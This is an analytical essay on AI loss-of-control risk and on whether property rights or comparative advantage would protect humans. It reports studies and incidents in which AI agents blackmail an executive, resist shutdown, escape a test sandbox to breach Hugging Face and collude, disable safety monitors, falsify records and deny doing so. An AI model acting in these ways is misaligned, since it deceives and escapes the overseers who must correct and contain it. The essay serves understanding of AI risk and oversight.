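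Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the probability of only one scenario, and humans could lose control in other ways. Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but he leaves out coups by people using obedient AI.

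To see how much this could matter, imagine six routes to losing control, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

If all six routes have the same cause and always occur together, the total risk is still 5%, but blocking one route would not reduce it because the other five would remain open. If the routes are independent, blocking one cuts the total from about 26% to 23%. Whether the routes share a cause therefore affects both the total risk and how much blocking one route reduces it.

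People may also set the later premises too low. To judge the fifth, they have to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, and people in that world are probably not coping well. Carlsmith reached about the same answer when he restated the argument with three premises and when he recast it as an argument that things will go well. He admits that this proves little, since he was used to his original version. He also thinks his estimate might be too high, because most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it and because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

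### Is an AI easier to shape than a person?

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers have far more influence over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can read and directly adjust every number in a model to encourage the behaviour they want. Developers can also test copies of the model in thousands of invented situations. Belrose and Pope expect models to learn human values early, because those values appear in nearly everything people write.

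These are real advantages, but developers still have to know what to reward. When the agent in OpenAI's training took over its machine to change a time, the training method strengthened that behaviour as efficiently as it would have strengthened honest work. Also, a person can read every number in a model without knowing what the model will do.

Pessimists add that methods which work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. OpenAI has already met a mild form of this problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for a long time. This persistence made the model useful but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's existing tests had missed some failures, which staff noticed only after they began using the model. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring.

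That episode suggests that developers can fix the problems they notice. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), a guide from December, discusses the limits of each of the company's methods. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, OpenAI warns that good reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for trusting the next. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

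### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic set up situations in which an AI could gain by defying people. They gave 16 models from several companies access to email at an invented firm. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers told Claude not to do this kind of thing, its rate fell to 37%.

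The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentages don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. They knew of no real case. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, Claude blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it concluded the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it concluded it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a real situation if the model knows it is being tested.

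Palisade Research, a non-profit, studied shutdown more directly in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Its researchers gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found a simpler explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown, which looks like instrumental convergence. The models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and when the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. A desire to survive therefore seems unlikely to explain the result. People would still have a control problem if they had to phrase an order perfectly before a machine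 would stop.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

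The agents found one through an internal service that supplied them with software. They turned the service into a message board and also used it to reach the internet, so two barriers that looked separate had the same weak point. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days they also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI's security staff of unusual activity in the company's systems, and the next day the staff connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face.

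*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs six days of events at OpenAI. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

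The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated grader worked. They had already figured out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the grader would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for cheating this way, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its height quickly joined in, partly to help the others. A few refused. One agent hesitated to do unauthorised harm until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission.

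Some agents also falsified records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found altered outputs in transcripts the company had given them. All the examples they found were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the grader rather than people. This was deception but not scheming, because the agents showed no sign of hiding a plan for later.

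OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they flag. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, but it also found many ordinary faults. Staff had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security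 staff more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later repeated the tasks with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

These findings support the view that specific faults caused the attack. But OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during the model's training, which had rewarded some of this behaviour. The July attack may have resulted from a rare combination of events, but the behaviour behind it was not unusual for the model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that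 might be the last one people get.

Russell cited the attack in November as a significant loss of control, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. It falls short of the Safety Report's definition of a severe loss of control because OpenAI shut the agents down and isolated the model. OpenAI could do this partly because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to stay in power.

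### Incidents since the attack

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from cybersecurity tests that its staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and real systems installed it. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed, and an internal model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. A specific fault explains much of this, since none of it could have happened if staff had kept the tests offline.

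Counts of such incidents are harder to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. More people were using agents by then, and journalists were paying more attention, so the rise doesn't show that individual agents had become less reliable. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a much broader category. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

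Companies have caught some failures before release. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a "low" risk rating in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Such ratings deserve some weight, but they are a developer's judgement of its own product.

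After the July attack, OpenAI required monitoring for much of its work with powerful models. In October, two of its agents disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). The first, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent, had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off the alerts the app carried to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

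OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may have followed instructions too literally, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring. The first explanation fits the chat app case well but does little to explain the false denial. Developers need to know which is right, because clearer instructions would help an overly literal agent but not one that was trying to evade monitoring.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to fix a different safety problem, in which models follow malicious instructions hidden in text.

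GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that alignment may have declined despite the similar scores, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

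California sued OpenAI in the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If true, this would fit the idea that competition causes accidents. But after the July attack, OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run, which a simple picture of a race would not predict. OpenAI says this caused significant costs and delays.

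### Can AI help with the repairs?

If models improve faster than people can study them, developers may need AI to do much of the alignment research. The Hugging Face investigation was a small trial of this idea. It would have been impossible in the time available without GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the material, which was far too much for Wijk and colleagues to read. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

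The investigators also found the agents unreliable. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, missed the most important findings, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators thought a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though they found no example of this. Automated research of this kind is useful when people can check the results, which they couldn't do in the situations where they would need it most.

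Outside researchers may provide a better check. In November OpenAI began letting four organisations study its models from the inside (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of researchers but objects that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The researchers also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently.

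### Separate faults or one difficulty?

Engineers could point to a different immediate fault in nearly every case. Anthropic's staff connected tests to the internet, OpenAI left monitors off, and someone gave an agent a careless instruction about a chat app. Each of these faults has a remedy that can work very well.

But in many of these cases an agent pursued a result past a limit that people had set or taken for granted. The agents at OpenAI often did so knowingly. Developers can reward success much more easily than they can teach an agent when to give up, and more capable agents find ways to succeed that nobody thought to forbid. This looks like one underlying problem that appears wherever safeguards are weak. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the email incident fits the same pattern, because training for one purpose had effects that nobody intended.

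Even a hundredfold improvement in behaviour may not be enough when agents work together. As a crude estimate, it would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found the credentials used to get into Hugging Face. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents has to worry about the rare one that misbehaves and tells the others what it has found.

The problem may still be solvable. Some agents refused to join the attack, clear instructions ended shutdown resistance in the laboratory, and no agent in these incidents is known to have sought lasting power. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

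The view that control fails only when something specific goes wrong describes the events of 2026 fairly well. It is less comforting than it sounds, because OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. The company still had time to recover because the agents were not trying to prevent repairs and probably could not have done so for long. Developers of a superintelligence might have no chance to repair a failure on that scale, so they would have to solve the underlying problem before one happened.

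## Would property rights protect humans?

If developers can't be sure of giving a superintelligence the right goals, people might still be safe if it had its own reasons to respect their property. Many people without power already live well because others have such reasons. A ninety-year-old widow could not defend her savings against a strong young neighbour, but she is safe as long as he obeys the law, even if he doesn't like her or share her tastes. He has a reason to obey it because it also protects his own house.

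Hanson applied this reasoning to machines in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, which compared living among vastly more capable machines to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell in her new country, so she should care more about whether its people respect her property than about what they value. Hanson thought that if the machines used the same law among themselves as with humans, people could live comfortably as rentiers, on income from their investments, in a world they barely understood.

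But countries that welcome retirees have reasons to treat them well. They want more retirees to come and spend money, and a retiree's own government may complain if somebody robs her. Hanson's proposal needs a similar reason why machines that could take everything would obey the law.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2024 for giving AI systems legal freedom, including the right to own property and make contracts. At present, an AI that wants something its owner doesn't has no lawful way to get it. If it admits what it wants, its owner can retrain or delete it, so it can only give up, hide its aims or rebel. An AI that could earn money and spend it on its own projects could pursue its aims lawfully, so it would have less reason to rebel.

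Making AIs legally free would be a large concession. The law now lets a company switch off its AI whenever it likes, but a legally free AI could refuse. People would give up some control in return for a better chance of peace.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to work out when such a bargain would succeed. It starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The police and courts will back the company if the AI resists, so an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

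In their model, humans "attack" by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AIs, and AIs attack by permanently stopping people from pursuing human goals. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

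If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking therefore leaves the AIs better off whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

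Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a law against deleting AIs would be enough. It might work if it guaranteed 1,500 to AIs that obeyed and still left humans 3,500 from exploiting them. But suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, which would leave them less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also know that humans would be tempted to repeal a law that only cost them money.

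Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side gains 3 if both keep the deal. Without courts, a cheat would get 5 and the victim nothing, so neither side would risk the deal. With courts, a cheat would get only 2. A contract not to attack each other would not work, because the winner would have no court left to fear, but the two sides could enforce small contracts and keep making new ones for as long as both survived. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

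| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best result for both humans and AIs, but it isn't certain. An AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would show good faith more convincingly than a promise.

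### Does trade pay better than conquest?

There is some evidence that trade makes people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, the two sides had roughly equal abilities and could hurt each other.

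The calculation itself is also more fragile than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d

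This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%, which could be the case if trade is very frequent. If an AI discounts the future by 5% a year, its dealings with humans would have to earn it, every year, about 5% of the value of everything it could seize. That seems a lot if most of its business is with other AIs.

The model also lets trade create value forever but fixes the attacker's gain at 5,000. A victorious AI could keep using the land, power stations and computers it had seized, so trade with people would have to be worth more to it than whatever it could do with those things alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that once AIs have bought the resources they want, peace depends on human labour remaining valuable to them.

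A war would destroy resources, which gives both sides another reason to bargain. If it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40%, and both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. But this doesn't protect people's existing property. Suppose the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. The AI could expect about 98% from fighting, so on this reasoning it would accept peace only if it got at least that much. Humans who owned nearly everything would have to give up most of it to avoid a war.

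Salib and Goldstein say their proposal is for AIs of moderate power, which might beat humanity but couldn't count on doing so without serious losses. They think rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with almost no losses. They recognize that an AI could use its earnings to become that strong, so they would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy or improve themselves freely. They also suggest that people could build a system to cripple advanced chip production if AIs took over. These conditions are sensible, but somebody would have to enforce them against the AIs. The proposal may give people time while neither side is sure of winning, but they would need to use that time to find a more lasting solution.

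### Owners who no longer work

People who live off income from property have little labour to offer, so the argument from trade doesn't protect them for long. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that they would be safe anyway. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't divide up Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars' worth of property even without federal land. They could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so the robbers would soon find little to buy.

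Assadi's main historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, he told Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain all of these declines.

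The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Filan objects that humans in Assadi's future would produce nothing, so robbing them need not reduce production. Japan offers some support for his objection. After the Second World War, its government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland to the tenants at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The economy then grew rapidly for two decades, so investors evidently didn't conclude that the government would take factories next.

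Assadi answers that AIs would expect to become useless too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. The A systems still earn wages, but they can see that newer models will one day replace them, leaving them only their savings. If B and C can rob humans for being useless, they could later rob A for the same reason. The A systems therefore have an interest in protecting the property of owners who no longer work, much as a fifty-year-old worker has an interest in keeping pensions safe.

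The most advanced AIs might not share this fear. Filan imagines that they do 60% of all work and can never become obsolete, while weaker AIs do the other 40%. Assadi thinks the stronger AIs would still hesitate, because the weaker ones might demand higher wages, stop working or destroy their own computers if they felt threatened. Filan replies that the stronger AIs could take over those computers and run more copies of themselves. The states that conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of their own citizens, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people.

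Assadi also expects property rights to encourage better alignment. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI willingly repaid it, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to repay it. Filan points out that a company able to do this could probably train the AI to behave well in other ways, which would make property rights less necessary. Assadi replies that later generations of AI may drift away from the values of the first, in which case property rights would still protect people after alignment no longer did.

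### A rule that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach on their book's website, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They doubt there will be many AIs of similar strength, since one might dominate the others or several might merge. But even if AIs needed secure property among themselves, they could agree to respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. A man who takes eggs from his hen doesn't make his neighbours fear that he will steal from them. Humans never respected the dodo's property, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect that of people from other cultures.

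Assadi's argument depends on how AIs would interpret the seizure of human property. AIs that might become useless themselves would have reason to worry if they saw it as robbing the useless, but not if they saw it as robbing humans. Both descriptions fit the same act, and AIs that wanted human property would have a strong reason to promote the second.

AIs might also be able to reassure one another in ways that people can't. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty or jointly build a new AI to enforce their agreements. Humans could not safely join in, because they couldn't tell a fair design from one meant to cheat them. Assadi replies that neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and that one party could hide a flaw in the jointly built enforcer. He is probably right that AIs would not trust one another perfectly. But they might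 need only enough trust to keep a simple rule against robbing other AIs, and humans have often kept such rules among themselves.

He also points out that very unequal parties can share a legal system. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his cart. Animals are a poor comparison, he argues, because people can't negotiate with them. This is a fair reply to the comparison with dodos, but the ice cream seller has a government that is stronger than Amazon and that his neighbours can vote out. Only superintelligences would have that kind of power over a society of superintelligences.

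Conquest gives a better idea of what happens when no stronger authority exists, and the record is mixed. Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking all of a people's property clearly benefited those who took it. British settlers killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in a colonial war, and the authorities removed the survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died.

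Assadi blames the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. This is doubtful, because George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded most of the survivors to leave by negotiating with them in the 1830s. In any case, the settlers who took all of Tasmania kept buying and selling its land under English law, evidently without fearing that the government would treat them as it had treated the Tasmanians.

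The Cherokee are an even harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States and many had taken up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against Georgia, but the federal government still drove them off their land a few years later. Assadi argues that this harmed the United States itself, since other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them grew costlier. He may be right, but that did not save the Cherokee's land, and white Americans remained confident in their own property.

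These examples suggest that sharing a legal system with a stronger group gives some protection, but much less if the stronger group can easily tell its own members from outsiders. Assadi partly agrees. He thinks expropriation would be more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly, and less likely if many kinds of AI gradually joined companies and institutions alongside people. He adds that enslaving AIs would give them a reason to unite against humans. He put the chance of a sudden software intelligence explosion at 5% to 10%, but that was before Anthropic reported that Claude was leading a quarter of its AI research.

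Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the important decisions to mice. Nobody can predict when or how the humans would change this arrangement, but it is hard to believe they never would.

### A predator that plans ahead

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that even if the law failed completely and an AI could take whatever it liked, it might not take everything, just as a farmer saves seed corn for the next crop. The AI in his example doesn't care about people. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. He considers four situations, each generally worse for humans than the one before.

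| Humans' position | What restrains the AI | Likely result if the restraint works |
|---|---|---|
| Their government can punish the AI | Punishment costs it more than theft would gain | The AI buys the zinc |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | It loses future zinc if they leave | It takes a moderate share |
| They have nowhere to go | They produce less if it takes everything | It taxes them |
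| The AI has only one chance to take anything | They produce no surplus until it pays | It pays in advance |

A threat to punish theft works only if carrying it out would hurt humans less than the theft itself. People could threaten to move part of their production from a stronger AI to a rival AI that takes less, as a company might threaten to leave a country with high taxes. This fails if the AIs collude.

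An AI without rivals would own, in effect, a share of everything people will ever produce. Let S be what it gains by taking everything this year and s what it gains in each later year, once people have little reason to work. Let T be what it could collect every year by taxing them moderately. If it values a unit of next year's income at δ units today, where δ is between 0 and 1, taxing pays at least as well as theft when

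T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

For example, if S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, taxing is at least as good when δ is two thirds or more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it wouldn't grow old and could keep backup copies. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

But patience protects people only if T is greater than s, which Thompson assumes. If an AI could earn 60 a year instead of 10 by removing the people and putting its own machines on their land, taking everything would be more profitable from the first year onwards, and a patient AI would give the later gains more weight. In the model, people are therefore safe only while they use their resources more productively, from the AI's point of view, than it could itself. Even an immortal AI might be impatient. Assadi's AIs expect newer models to overtake them, which gives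 them a reason to defend property but also to seize what they can before they weaken.

If the AI has only one chance to take anything, humans can refuse to produce more than they need. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay in advance if it wants any. Thompson borrows this idea from research on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Their victims kept little worth stealing, so the bandits paid in advance for goods that the victims delivered later. But unlike bandits who come and go, a superintelligence could stay and force people to work, a possibility that the one-chance model leaves out.

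Elsewhere in the paper, Thompson argues that a patient AI would feed, educate and give healthcare to enslaved humans if this increased their output, and that its self-interest would limit pointless cruelty. Slaveholders in the American South had a similar interest in productive workers, but they still whipped people and sold their children. Thompson shows that a selfish superintelligence need not kill everyone, but in most of his cases people survive without secure property or any real control.

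### Old owners and new wealth

Even if AIs never stole anything, humans could end up owning only a small share of wealth. A writer who publishes as L Rudolf L argued in 2024 that capital will by default matter more than ever once AI can replace human labour. An owner could pay for more copies of an AI instead of having to find and recruit talented people. People without capital would lose their main way of moving up. On this view, those who are rich when such AI arrives have a good chance of staying on top.

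Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would keep humans in charge. He points to Britain's landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats had the money to dominate industry, and some profited from coal and canals. But people from outside the aristocracy built most of the factories, and their fortunes eventually outweighed the old estates. This happened without anyone confiscating the land, although later taxes sped it up.

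Both claims could be true. Capital might matter more than ever even if most of it belonged to new owners, and this time those owners could be AIs with property rights.

Suppose humans begin with 99% of all wealth, and it grows by 5% a year after they have paid for what they consume. AIs own the other 1%, which grows by 15% a year. Their holdings are equal after t years, where

99 × 1.05^t = 1 × 1.15^t

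t = ln 99 / ln(1.15/1.05) ≈ 50.5

So after about 50 years AIs would own half of everything, though human wealth would have grown nearly twelvefold. After another 50 years the original shares would be reversed, with AIs owning about 99%. Humans would be more than 130 times as rich as at the start.

These growth rates are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the gap between them. AIs might reinvest nearly all their income, while people spend some of theirs on things like food and holidays. AIs might also find better investments, or charge people for managing theirs. People could narrow the gap by buying shares in businesses that AIs run. If their investments also returned 15% each year and they spent 2% of their wealth, their wealth would grow by 13%, and AIs would need about 260 years to catch up. But if AIs were legally free, people could not own the AIs themselves. Assadi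 suggests that people could still own land, data and computing companies.

### Life, income or control?

If the law held, property rights would protect the income of people who own property. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, according to the World Inequality Report 2022. Someone who lives on wages and rents a flat would gain little from a guarantee that AIs will respect investments. She would depend on other people's generosity or on tax-funded support.

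Even owners' money might buy less than they expected. Machines could make most goods very cheap, but they could not make more land near a city, and AIs might use all the electricity they could get. People who owned 1% of the world's wealth would have to bid for both against AIs that owned the rest. Even if these people were 130 times as rich on paper, they might not be able to afford 130 times as much electricity. Those who already owned the land or power stations they needed would be safer.

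Property protects life less directly. An AI that respected a person's savings would have little reason to kill her for them, and AIs that depended on a shared legal system might avoid damaging it with a massacre. This protection seems most plausible if many AIs develop gradually, none can dominate the others, and most have something to lose. It would be weak against a single AI that needed nobody's trust. Even if there were many AIs, they might agree on a rule that excluded humans.

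Property rights would help humans least in keeping control. The owner of the hotel could dismiss her manager because the police would enforce her decision. If AIs had legal rights, people could refuse to do business with one but could not switch it off just because they disliked its plans. Human shareholders could still outvote AIs for a while, perhaps for several decades in the example above. After that, humans might be a good deal richer than when they started, but AIs would own most of the economy. If AIs also ran the courts and the police, people would keep their property only as long as the AIs chose to protect it.

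## Would comparative advantage keep humans needed?

Property protects people who own some, but most people live mainly on what they earn from work. The peace that Salib and Goldstein hope trade will bring would also last only while human labour is worth something to AIs. Some economists think human labour could stay valuable even if AI became better than people at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo published in 1817. He showed that England and Portugal could both gain by trading cloth and wine, even if Portugal needed less labour to make both.

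### Ricardo's law in numbers

Suppose an AI and a human can both do research and cook, and the AI is better at both.

| | Research in an hour | Meals in an hour | Research given up for one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 50 | 2 units |
| Human | 1 unit | 2 | 0.5 units |

The AI cooks 25 times as fast as the human but does research 100 times as fast. For each meal it cooks, the AI gives up 2 units of research, which economists call the meal's opportunity cost. The human gives up only half a unit, so she has a comparative advantage in cooking even though the AI cooks faster.

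If she trades her meals for 1 unit of research each, an hour of cooking earns her 2 units, twice what she could produce by doing research herself. The AI gives up 1 unit per meal instead of the 2 it would lose by cooking. If it needs 50 meals, it can cook for an hour and lose 100 units of research, or trade 50 units for meals that take people 25 hours in total to make. Both sides gain at any rate between 0.5 and 2 units per meal.

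But the same figures limit what the human can earn. The AI won't pay more than 2 units for a meal, and she cooks two an hour, so she can earn at most 4 units an hour. She also needs land and energy for food, heat and housing. If the land and energy that sustain her for an hour could run the AI for six minutes, they would yield 10 units of research. The AI could outbid her for them, so she couldn't pay for her own upkeep. She needs them day and night, so they would cost her 240 units a day, and an eight-hour working day would earn her at most 32.

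The six-minute figure is invented but not absurd. A human body runs on about 100 watts and a leading AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so the energy that runs a body for an hour would run a chip for about six minutes. A very capable AI might need many chips, which would shorten that time, but farming and heating use far more energy than the human's body does, which would lengthen it. To break even on an eight-hour workday, she would have to live on resources that could run the AI for only 48 seconds per hour. If the AI became ten times better at both tasks without using more energy, her hour would still be worth at most 4 units, while the resources that sustain her for that hour would yield 100 if they ran the AI instead.

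### Scarce computing power

The best-known optimistic case comes from the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He describes an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because the investor's time is worth more spent making deals. Smith thinks AI could be in the investor's position because computing power (compute) is limited. Suppose the compute needed for a one-hour medical appointment would produce $1,000 of value there but $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor would produce $200 in the same hour. It still makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the doctor see the patient. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the same reason for optimism, that people are short of time while AI is short of compute. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has built an online tool for trying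 out such examples.

When readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap, Smith answered that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so using AI for a doctor's appointment would mean giving up something more valuable. He suggested that if output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay a human doctor $2,000.

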